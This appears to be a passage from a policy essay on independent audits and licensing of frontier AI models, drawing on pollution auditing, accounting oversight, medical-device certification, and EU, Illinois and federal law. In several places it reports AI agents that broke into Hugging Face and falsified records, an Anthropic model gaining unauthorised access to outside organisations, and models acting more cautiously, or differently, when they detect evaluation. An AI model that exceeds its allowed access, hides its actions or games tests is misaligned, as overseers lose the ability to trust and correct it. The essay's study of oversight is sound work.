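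The experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, a better-paid auditor could keep the money and still take a bribe. Even with back-checks, an auditor who needed the plant's business would benefit from a reputation for leniency. They also found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. Some false reporting remained, as auditors in the new system put 39% of soot and dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

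### What carries over to AI

The result about incentives probably applies to AI auditors too. A regulator could assign an auditor to Heron's developer and pay it from a levy without first settling any scientific question. Gujarat's experience also suggests that rotation and the threat of losing a licence achieve little if the company still chooses the auditor and nobody checks the work.

Back-checking is much harder to copy. In Gujarat, two teams could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same method and compare the result with a legal limit. AI has no agreed measurement of this kind. If one team makes Heron explain how to attack a water company and another fails, the second may have been lenient, less skilled or unlucky. Paying auditors to match the checker's result could discourage them from trying new methods, since an attack that only they discovered would count as an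 error.

Inspectors could repeat some parts of an AI audit. They could run a fixed set of questions on a stored copy of the model, check whether a filter was on, or compare the date of a release with the date of its test report. For harder judgements, they could give two auditors the same evidence and see how often the auditors agree.

There are also few AI audits, which makes random checks less likely to catch a dishonest auditor. In Gujarat, if an auditor falsified ten readings, the colleges had an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of checking at least one. If an AI auditor did two dishonest audits a year and inspectors repeated a random fifth of all audits, they would have only a 36% chance of checking at least one of the two. Inspectors would do better to check part of every AI audit.

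The plants also cleaned up because a regulator could punish them. Honest AI audits may change little if nobody acts on the findings.

### Who inspects financial auditors

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. Andersen collapsed too. The risk to its reputation had not been enough to make it careful. In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, supervises the PCAOB. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen also supported requiring companies to rotate their auditors, but Congress did not adopt this. Listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

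The PCAOB inspects firms with 100 or more listed clients every year, and other firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and examine the evidence behind them. The most serious findings concern audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In its report on KPMG, the PCAOB (2026) found 8 such audits among the 64 it reviewed in 2025. It cautions that such a finding does not necessarily mean that the client's accounts are wrong.

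George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, examines the recent results in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). The share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies fell very quickly at the four largest firms, known as the Big Four:

| Inspection year | Big Four together | Ernst & Young |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 37% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% |
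| 2025 | 8% | 5% |

Smaller firms did worse, with 2025 deficiency rates of 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton (Flook, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*). A year earlier, inspectors found problems in 39% of all audits they examined, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). Even with regular inspections, then, auditors in a mature profession often fail to gather enough evidence.

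Kramer doubts that the Big Four improved as much as the figures suggest. If the earlier trend had continued, their 2025 rate would have been between 14% and 17%. He calculates a 1 in 14,000 chance that random variation explains the fall from 2024. The firms may have improved greatly, or the board may have become more lenient. The SEC had cut the board's budget and replaced all but one of its members. Firms can also ask the board to change a draft report, then ask the SEC to review the final one, and the law keeps these exchanges secret. Kramer admits that his suspicion of interference is speculative.

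Enforcement weakened over the same period. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the board took 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 in 2024, and that its fines fell by half. A body that inspects auditors needs protection from political pressure as well as from the firms it inspects.

### A certifier that checked the wrong things

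The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women around the world. It filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. Under European law, PIP had chosen and paid a private certifier, the German company TÜV Rheinland, to assess its quality system.

According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, TÜV, the certifier, visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected. PIP could therefore hide the industrial silicone before each visit and show TÜV paperwork for the approved kind. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

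The PIP case shows that a certificate is worth little if the certifier relies on what the company chooses to show. It does not prove that TÜV, the certifier, was lenient to keep a client, because PIP deceived it. Purchase records could have revealed that PIP was buying too little medical silicone for the number of implants it made. Computing records can expose an undisclosed AI model in the same way.

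The threat of liability gave TÜV only an uncertain reason to inspect more closely. The EU court held that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records, though they had to act on signs that a product might break the rules. Germany's highest civil court then rejected a patient's claim against TÜV, but a Paris appeals court found the company negligent in 2021. The EU has since made unannounced visits to device makers compulsory.

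### Approving and protecting AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This non-profit body would set standards, inspect audits and remove the accreditation of bad auditors. A government would give final approval to its standards. The body could hire a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access. To keep one government or industry from controlling it, several governments would appoint and remove board members, and many members would come from outside both AI and auditing. The PCAOB's recent history is a good reason to share those appointments, but governments that disagree could leave seats empty.

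Accreditation would come in levels. All accredited auditors would need basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialists could qualify in fields such as cybersecurity or biological risks. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit, which would help train them.

American states have started to build parts of this system. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California has created a register of AI auditors, and only those on it may offer or conduct AI audits. A second Californian law requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors. Until California has good standards, being on the register will show that an auditor is allowed to work, but not that the auditor is competent. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend how the state should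 license auditors, and its legislators may consider a bill in early 2027. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would have the federal government license verification organisations.

Auditors also need legal protection. A developer might sue over a report that lowers its share price, or suspend the account of a researcher who broke its terms of use by testing the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues recommend a "safe harbour", a legal rule that protects people who test in good faith, disclose weaknesses responsibly and do not misuse what they learn. Developers could promise much of this in their contracts without waiting for a law. The AI Evaluator Forum says evaluators also need funding that continues even if their findings are unflattering.

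The protection should not be so broad that nobody is responsible for a harm. If a law protected Heron's developer because it had passed an audit, and the auditor because it had acted in good faith, a victim might be unable to claim compensation from either. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving developers broad protection in return for a shallow audit.

### Few qualified people, many with shares

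In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Funding is becoming less of an obstacle for some of these organisations. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Training enough experts takes longer. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, who already have many of the technical skills.

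Many experts hold shares in AI companies, often because they used to work there. Excluding them all might leave too few auditors, but an auditor with shares in Heron's developer would lose money by reporting a serious danger. Brundage and colleagues would forbid the lead auditor to hold shares directly in the audited company and make everyone else on the team disclose theirs. But former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly. An auditor with shares in a rival could gain from a harsh report, so disclosure should cover those shares too.

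Some people who argue for audits have ties to AI companies or to organisations that might do the auditing. Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits. AVERI has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if audits became compulsory. These ties are a reason to have outsiders on any body that sets the rules, though they don't refute the arguments for audits.

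### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research argues for stationing evaluators inside companies, citing the Hugging Face attack. The attack arose during development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Evaluators on the premises can also talk to staff, which Chiodo thinks matters more than having documents, since an auditor with a million files and nobody to explain them can do very little.

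But Chiodo also worries that evaluators who work inside a company will join its staff for Friday drinks, become friends with them and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them.

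Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, so they can order changes even if they like its staff. Evaluators whom the company can dismiss have to consider what it will tolerate, which probably matters more than any friendships they have with its staff.

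Transluce has published the terms of its six-week pilot at OpenAI, which show how much control a company can keep. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI provides computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model. If an evaluator working under these terms found similar behaviour in such a model, it could not tell the public.

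The terms also include some useful protections. Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, to which it can also take complaints.

Models may also behave unusually well for embedded evaluators. In August 2026, Transluce researchers found that models answered somewhat more cautiously when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employees. The effect was small on average, but an evaluator who uses an employee's account should repeat some tests as an ordinary customer.

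Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedding evaluators in a company may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. The access seems worth having despite the risk of capture, if people outside the company also judge the evidence. For example, an embedded team could collect the evidence, and a team that had never worked on the premises could write the conclusion. A regulator could also rotate the embedded staff and take away the company's power to dismiss them.

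### Private auditors or government testers

Government testers do not depend on fees from AI companies, and a legislature can give them the power to demand evidence. They may also know classified details about weapons or cyberattacks that a private auditor could not see. In early 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart had far less.

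Public money does not guarantee access, however. The British institute could not properly test the final safeguards of GPT-5.5 before release. Governments also have conflicts of interest. They may buy an AI company's products, want it to beat foreign rivals, or press a testing body to be lenient. Private firms can offer higher salaries and try different methods, and governments may trust them more than they trust another state's officials.

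Gujarat's new system used both private and public bodies. Private firms did the routine audits, while other institutions assigned them, paid them and checked their readings. For AI, a public body could assign accredited private auditors and pay them from a levy, and government testers could repeat part of each audit. The government would then need fewer testers than if it did every audit itself, and developers would no longer choose their own auditors.

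## Laws that require outside assessment without prior approval

The European Union and Illinois both let a developer choose its own assessor and release a model without prior approval. The developer must document the risks, let outsiders examine its work and answer for failures afterwards. Models reach the public sooner than they would if they needed a licence, but the authorities may have to deal with a danger while people are already using the model.

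### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from attack.

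The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, not the Act itself, requires an outsider to do the evaluation. The Code is a 2025 document that developers can sign to show how they will comply with the Act. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission. A company that refuses must show the Commission another adequate way to meet the same duties.

If Heron's developer has signed the Code, qualified independent evaluators must test the model for systemic risks before the developer offers it in France, in addition to the developer's own tests. The developer can skip the outside tests for a particular risk if Heron is at least as safe in that respect as an existing model that qualifies as a safe reference under the Code. It can also go ahead without them if it looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody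 qualified. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions depend at first on the developer's own judgement. A company could make the second exception more likely to apply by offering evaluators poor terms, though the Commission could object that the search for evaluators was inadequate. Even an honest search might fail, since so few people do this work. The evaluators' work is also narrower than a full audit, because they only test the model and don't check whether managers followed the company's own rules.

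The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers the office can use in sequence. First, it can demand documents and information, and a company that gives incomplete or misleading answers faces a fine. If the answers are not enough, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. These experts would work for the Commission, so the developer could not pick lenient ones. Finally, the Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

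Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion is €300 million.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. The office says it prefers to start with technical discussions with companies. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

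After AI agents from OpenAI broke into outside systems, a Commission spokesman told developers on September 11 to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

In October, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and a second incident, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered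 documents, but the office judged them insufficient. The office's power to demand more is the main difference between its position and METR's at OpenAI, where the company decided what to hand over. A request for information is an early step and, as Nemko Digital points out, not a finding that anyone broke the rules.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that its duties concern models on the EU market, while most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model. If the Act does not cover such cases, the Commission could inspect a finished chatbot but would have little power over a dangerous experiment that came before it.

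The 2026 amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, left the August enforcement date for general-purpose models unchanged but postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for those built into regulated products. From December 2, 2026, the amendments also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

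Providers generally have longer, until August 2, 2027, to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the EU AI Act, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

### The Illinois audit

Illinois was the first American state to require audits of frontier developers. The bill, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

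The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a safety framework from January 1, 2028. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. From the same date, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, the company must hire an independent auditor every year.

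The auditor checks compliance with all of these duties, including whether the framework covers the ten topics, whether the company follows it, and whether the company published a report with each new model. The auditor also checks compliance with the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. But the company sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the act does not specify how strict they must be.

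The act's fairly basic independence rules bar the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bar the auditor's pay from depending on the results. The auditor must be competent and have worked with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether other paid work for the developer would disqualify an auditor. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can replace it the next year. The act does not require anyone to repeat any of the auditor's work, although the Gujarat experiment suggests that such checks matter.

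The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The act does not mention interviews with staff or tests on the models. An auditor could argue that it needs both, but a company could reply that "materials" means only documents. The company may also require the auditor to read material on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor without notes would struggle to defend a disputed finding months later.

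The report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, recommend improvements, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It also lists the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, the methods they used and the kinds of information they examined. The lead auditor signs it.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Both can ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, but the act gives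 no official a clear right to read it. Illinois officials could therefore have to trust the report's conclusions without seeing the main evidence, as readers of METR's report on Anthropic did.

Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to hire an auditor and breaking the company's own framework, so a critical audit could give the attorney general the evidence for a case. The sums are small for these companies. If Heron's developer had $10 billion in yearly revenue, it would take in $1 million in less than an hour.

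From January 1, 2027, the act also forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. Unlike a licensing law, the act does not let the agency refuse a complete filing because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

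### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but neither requires an audit. Supporters wanted an audit requirement in both laws, but it was dropped from both, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

California requires a large developer to explain how it uses outside assessors, and to say in the report on each new model how far they were involved. A developer could comply by saying they were not involved. The state must then rely on the developer's own account, on reports of incidents and on employees who come forward.

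Illinois's audits may also help California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as a national standard in practice, because developers operate their models nationwide. If a company uses one framework in all three states, the Illinois auditor will check a document that California and New York also rely on. Officials in those two states can read the public version of the audit report, which may be all that Illinois officials receive.

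In December 2026, a California bill called the Assure Act proposed placing auditors inside AI companies. Much would depend on who could dismiss these auditors and who controlled what they published, as with the evaluators already working inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create two kinds of outside assessment nationwide. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors from both parties, as Ripon Advance reports in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

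The first is a yearly compliance audit for large developers. It closely follows the Illinois model, with the same rules on financial interests and pay, but the auditor's right of access also covers staff and systems. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which would make it harder for a company to pass its audit with a framework that contained almost no commitments.

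The bill is inconsistent about whether federal officials could read the full audit report. One clause gives them a copy with the company's redactions, but another requires a company that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

The second kind of assessment would apply only to very large developers. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a federal licence to assess AI developers. To get the licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence in several situations, for example if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy, and the developer had failed to carry it out.

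The verification process has several steps:

1. The IVO examines the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including those for models that the company uses only internally.
2. At least every six months, it sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate over a private draft of the report first.
3. The developer has 14 days to say how it will carry out the recommendations.
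4. The IVO has seven days to say whether this response is adequate.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion.

If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the IVO must report this within seven days. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can consider an emergency order. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. Federal officials could request the unredacted report and its supporting evidence, and could challenge redactions in the public version.

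The developer would still choose its IVO and could look for a lenient one among those with licences. The bill would also protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. This protection might persuade cautious firms to take on risky clients, but it would leave loss of the licence as the main penalty for careless work.

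Verification might also start late, because the duty begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with the capacity to take on a client. If no organisation qualified, the largest developers would have yearly compliance audits but no verification.

A company that received a bad report would have to describe its response, but the bill leaves the rules on when corrective action is compulsory to later regulations. Penalties for breaking the verification rules could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so refusing an IVO access for 30 days could cost $30 million.

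### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, and regulate how businesses use AI. Their attorneys general could also request federal reports and sue under the act.

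Some companies would lose a duty without gaining an equivalent one. A developer with $600 million in yearly revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years would need an audit in Illinois but would fall below the federal spending threshold.

The timing could leave another gap in audits, because the clause on state laws has no delayed starting date, while the federal audit duty would begin up to a year after enactment. If the bill became law in December 2027, Illinois might lose the power to enforce its audits just before they began, and federal audits might not start until December 2028. A court might decide that the word "new" spares existing state laws, though this would conflict with the sponsors' summary.

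On September 16, 2026, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan call for House leaders to act on AI. A day later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Following a framework or keeping risk low

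An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises or judge whether its models are safe enough, and the two assessments can reach different conclusions. Suppose Heron's developer promises to delay release only if Heron can attack a water company without human help, and tests then show that Heron can guide an amateur through the attack. An auditor who checks compliance would find that the developer followed its framework, but an IVO could find the framework inadequate and recommend a stricter threshold.

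The FRONTIER Act considers safeguards acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how large and how probable each is. One way to apply this test is to compare expected values. Suppose an IVO expects Heron to bring $20 billion in benefits over a year, and sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will contribute to a disaster costing $5 trillion:

expected loss = 0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion

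Heron passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $50 billion and Heron fails. The result changes at 1 in 250, and nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster that precisely. Two competent IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The test also allows a very useful model to be more dangerous than a less useful one, and it does not account for whether the people who bear the risk also get the benefits.

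Compliance is easier to check, because two auditors with the same records should usually agree on whether the company broke its rules, and a court can follow their reasoning. But the result is only as useful as the rules. The FRONTIER Act would use both methods for the largest companies, which seems sensible because a company can ignore good rules or carefully follow bad ones.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act verification | EU Code evaluation |
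|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who undergoes it | Large developers | Large developers | Very large developers | Signatories that provide models with systemic risk |
| What the assessor judges | Compliance with the act's duties and the company's framework | Compliance with the company's framework | Whether safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable | The model's results in tests for systemic risks |
| How often | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months | For each model, with exceptions |
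| Assessor needs a licence | No | No | Yes | No |
| Officials' access to the full report | No clear right | Clauses conflict | On request | The Commission can demand it |
| Status | From 2028 | Bill | Bill | Voluntary code |

### Serious incidents that nobody has to report

Authorities also rely on developers to report safety incidents. Illinois requires a report within 72 hours of a "critical safety incident", or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York also sets a 72-hour limit, while California allows 15 days in ordinary cases.

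The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. In Illinois and California, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied Heron's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under this part of the definition until someone was injured or killed. By then, the thieves might have removed the safeguards and made many copies.

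The attack on Hugging Face shows how much can fall outside such a definition. METR's account mentions no deaths or injuries, and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. Under the Illinois definition, a duty to report would probably depend on a separate clause about models that deceive their developer to undermine its controls. The agents put false entries in their records, but the clause also requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk, and a company could argue that a few small experiments did not show this.

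The FRONTIER Act removes the injury condition, so any theft of weights or loss of control would count. But the Act does not define loss of control, so a developer might claim that it never lost control of agents it could have switched off, even if it did not notice what they were doing.

The EU's definition of a serious incident also focuses on harm, such as death, serious damage to property or the environment, and disruption of critical infrastructure. Signatories to the Code of Practice go further and agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days. Such a rule gives an authority time to act before a thief uses the model.

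### Industry's objections

OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, while an industry trade group opposed it, according to da Costa's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*.

Critics often complain that each state will write different rules, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors use this argument for a single national standard. So far the differences are modest, since the three state laws share many definitions and duties. Illinois would also let a developer comply by following federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent, if those rules include an independent audit. The complaint will have more force if other states require audits with different standards. Governor JB Pritzker blamed Congress for leaving the work to the states, saying when he signed the Illinois law that many in Washington were "captive to special interests", as the Springfield Business Journal reports.

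Companies also object to the legal uncertainty. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025, arguing that the Code created uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the AI Act. Companies that don't sign can still comply with the Act, but they have to persuade the Commission that their own approach is adequate, which may be less certain than following the Code.

The cost of an audit is easier to assess. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the first AI Assurance Level would cost at most $600,000, about 0.1% of the yearly revenue that makes a developer "large" in Illinois. Staff time and security arrangements would add to this, but probably not enough to burden a company of that size. The revenue threshold also removes much of the concern about small firms.

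The objection that auditing is not ready is harder to answer. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but none exist yet for frontier AI. A document review that missed the main dangers could still meet the law's wording. MultiState notes that the delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. A guaranteed market should encourage firms to hire and train people, but it will attract weak auditors as well as good ones, and Illinois has not assigned any agency to tell them apart.

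## How a licence for a language model would work

A licence would require a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Illinois and the European Union instead let developers release a model first and hold them accountable afterwards. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a licence for language models, although China's filing system works much like one. People who design AI licences therefore borrow from other industries, mainly medicines, aircraft and nuclear power.

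*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) considered licensing as one way to enforce safety standards. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) gave a much more detailed design. In this design, a hypothetical Federal AI Administration would license every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, following the steps that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses for new types of aircraft.

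| Regulator | What a company needs permission for | Main evidence | Where the comparison with a language model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Each phase of human trials, then sale | Laboratory studies, then trials on growing numbers of people | Patients don't try to make a drug fail, but attackers search for a model's weaknesses |
| FAA | A new aircraft design, then the factory that builds it | Ground and flight tests against detailed rules | Engineers largely know what an aircraft must withstand, but nobody has such a list for models |
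| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Building a reactor, then operating it | An analysis of how the plant prevents and contains accidents | A reactor stays where it is, but anyone with a copy of the weights can move it |

### What the licence covers

A government could license the company, the training run, the finished model or a particular use of it.

Licensing the company, as regulators license banks, would suit risks that come from the whole business, but the licence would be little evidence of whether the company's next model is safe.

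If the training run needs a licence, the regulator decides before the model is trained. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this with the approval that regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. A training licence would also cover the risks of theft and internal misuse before release. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's separate permissions to build and operate a reactor are a close parallel, except that an AI developer can only forecast what the finished model will do, whereas a reactor's builder knows this fairly exactly about the plant.

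A licence for the finished model resembles an aircraft type certificate, which covers every aircraft built to the same design. The comparison fits because copies of a model are exactly alike, but it is imperfect because the same model can be safe behind one set of filters and dangerous behind a weaker set.

The FDA approves a drug for particular illnesses, so a regulator might approve a language model for customer service but not for laboratory work. This limit would be hard to enforce with a general-purpose chatbot, since a model approved for customer service may still answer questions about viruses.

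Salvador combines two of these options. The developer needs one permission to start training and another to release the model, and the second specifies how the developer may offer it. Under this system, Heron's developer might get permission to use the model internally months before getting permission to offer it to the public.

### What the developer submits

Before training, the developer would describe the model's design and data, the training schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. It would also predict how well the model would do on tests given at several points during training.

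Suppose Heron's developer predicts that, halfway through training, the model will solve 35% to 45% of a set of hacking problems. If Heron solves 60%, the developer must revise its later forecasts and may have to strengthen its security. If the model is far ahead of the forecast, the regulator can pause training. Salvador argues that this encourages honest predictions. A forecast that is too high makes the company pay for security it doesn't need, and one that is too low risks a pause. But forecasting dangerous skills is hard, and a developer could ask for a very wide range.

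During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the developer plans a test for each one. The developer then runs the tests, and the regulator repeats a sample of them with full access to the weights. FAA pilots check manufacturers' results similarly, by flying the aircraft themselves. Salvador suggests that the regulator not tell the developer which tests it will repeat.

Some requirements are too broad for a single test. For these, the developer could submit a safety case, as nuclear operators do in some countries. It would divide a claim such as "Heron will not help an amateur attack a water company" into smaller claims: the filter blocks nearly all such requests, staff notice the users who keep trying, and thieves cannot copy the weights. Each smaller claim would need its own evidence. A well-argued safety case can still miss a method of attack that nobody thought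 of. AI developers also have no records of how safeguards hold up under attack comparable to the decades of records nuclear engineers have on how often pumps and valves fail.

Regulators may be tempted to leave much of the checking to the company. The FAA lets approved employees of a manufacturer do many checks on its behalf, which saves public money and uses the people who know the design best. In 2024, Salvador praised the FAA's record, counting only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That count excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people on an aircraft type the FAA had approved. An AI regulator with few experts would be under even more pressure to delegate, and Salvador suggests that trusted developers could supply automated tests.

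A company can also cheat. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. Regulators learned of this in 2015, when an employee ignored instructions and told them. A language model that detects when it is being tested could also behave differently in tests than in use, without anyone at the company intending it.

### Who has to prove what

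In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that it had checked for flavour, appearance and smell, but not for toxicity. It contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

This put the burden of proof on the applicant, which matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a rule allows Heron at most one harmful answer per 1,000 ordinary requests, and a test of 1,000 requests finds none. As in the earlier audit example, this rules out only failure rates above about 0.3%, three times the limit. If the developer has to prove that Heron meets the rule, it can't release the model until it has tested about 3,000 requests without a harmful answer. It could release the model now if the regulator instead had to prove that Heron breaks the rule, because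 the test provides no such proof.

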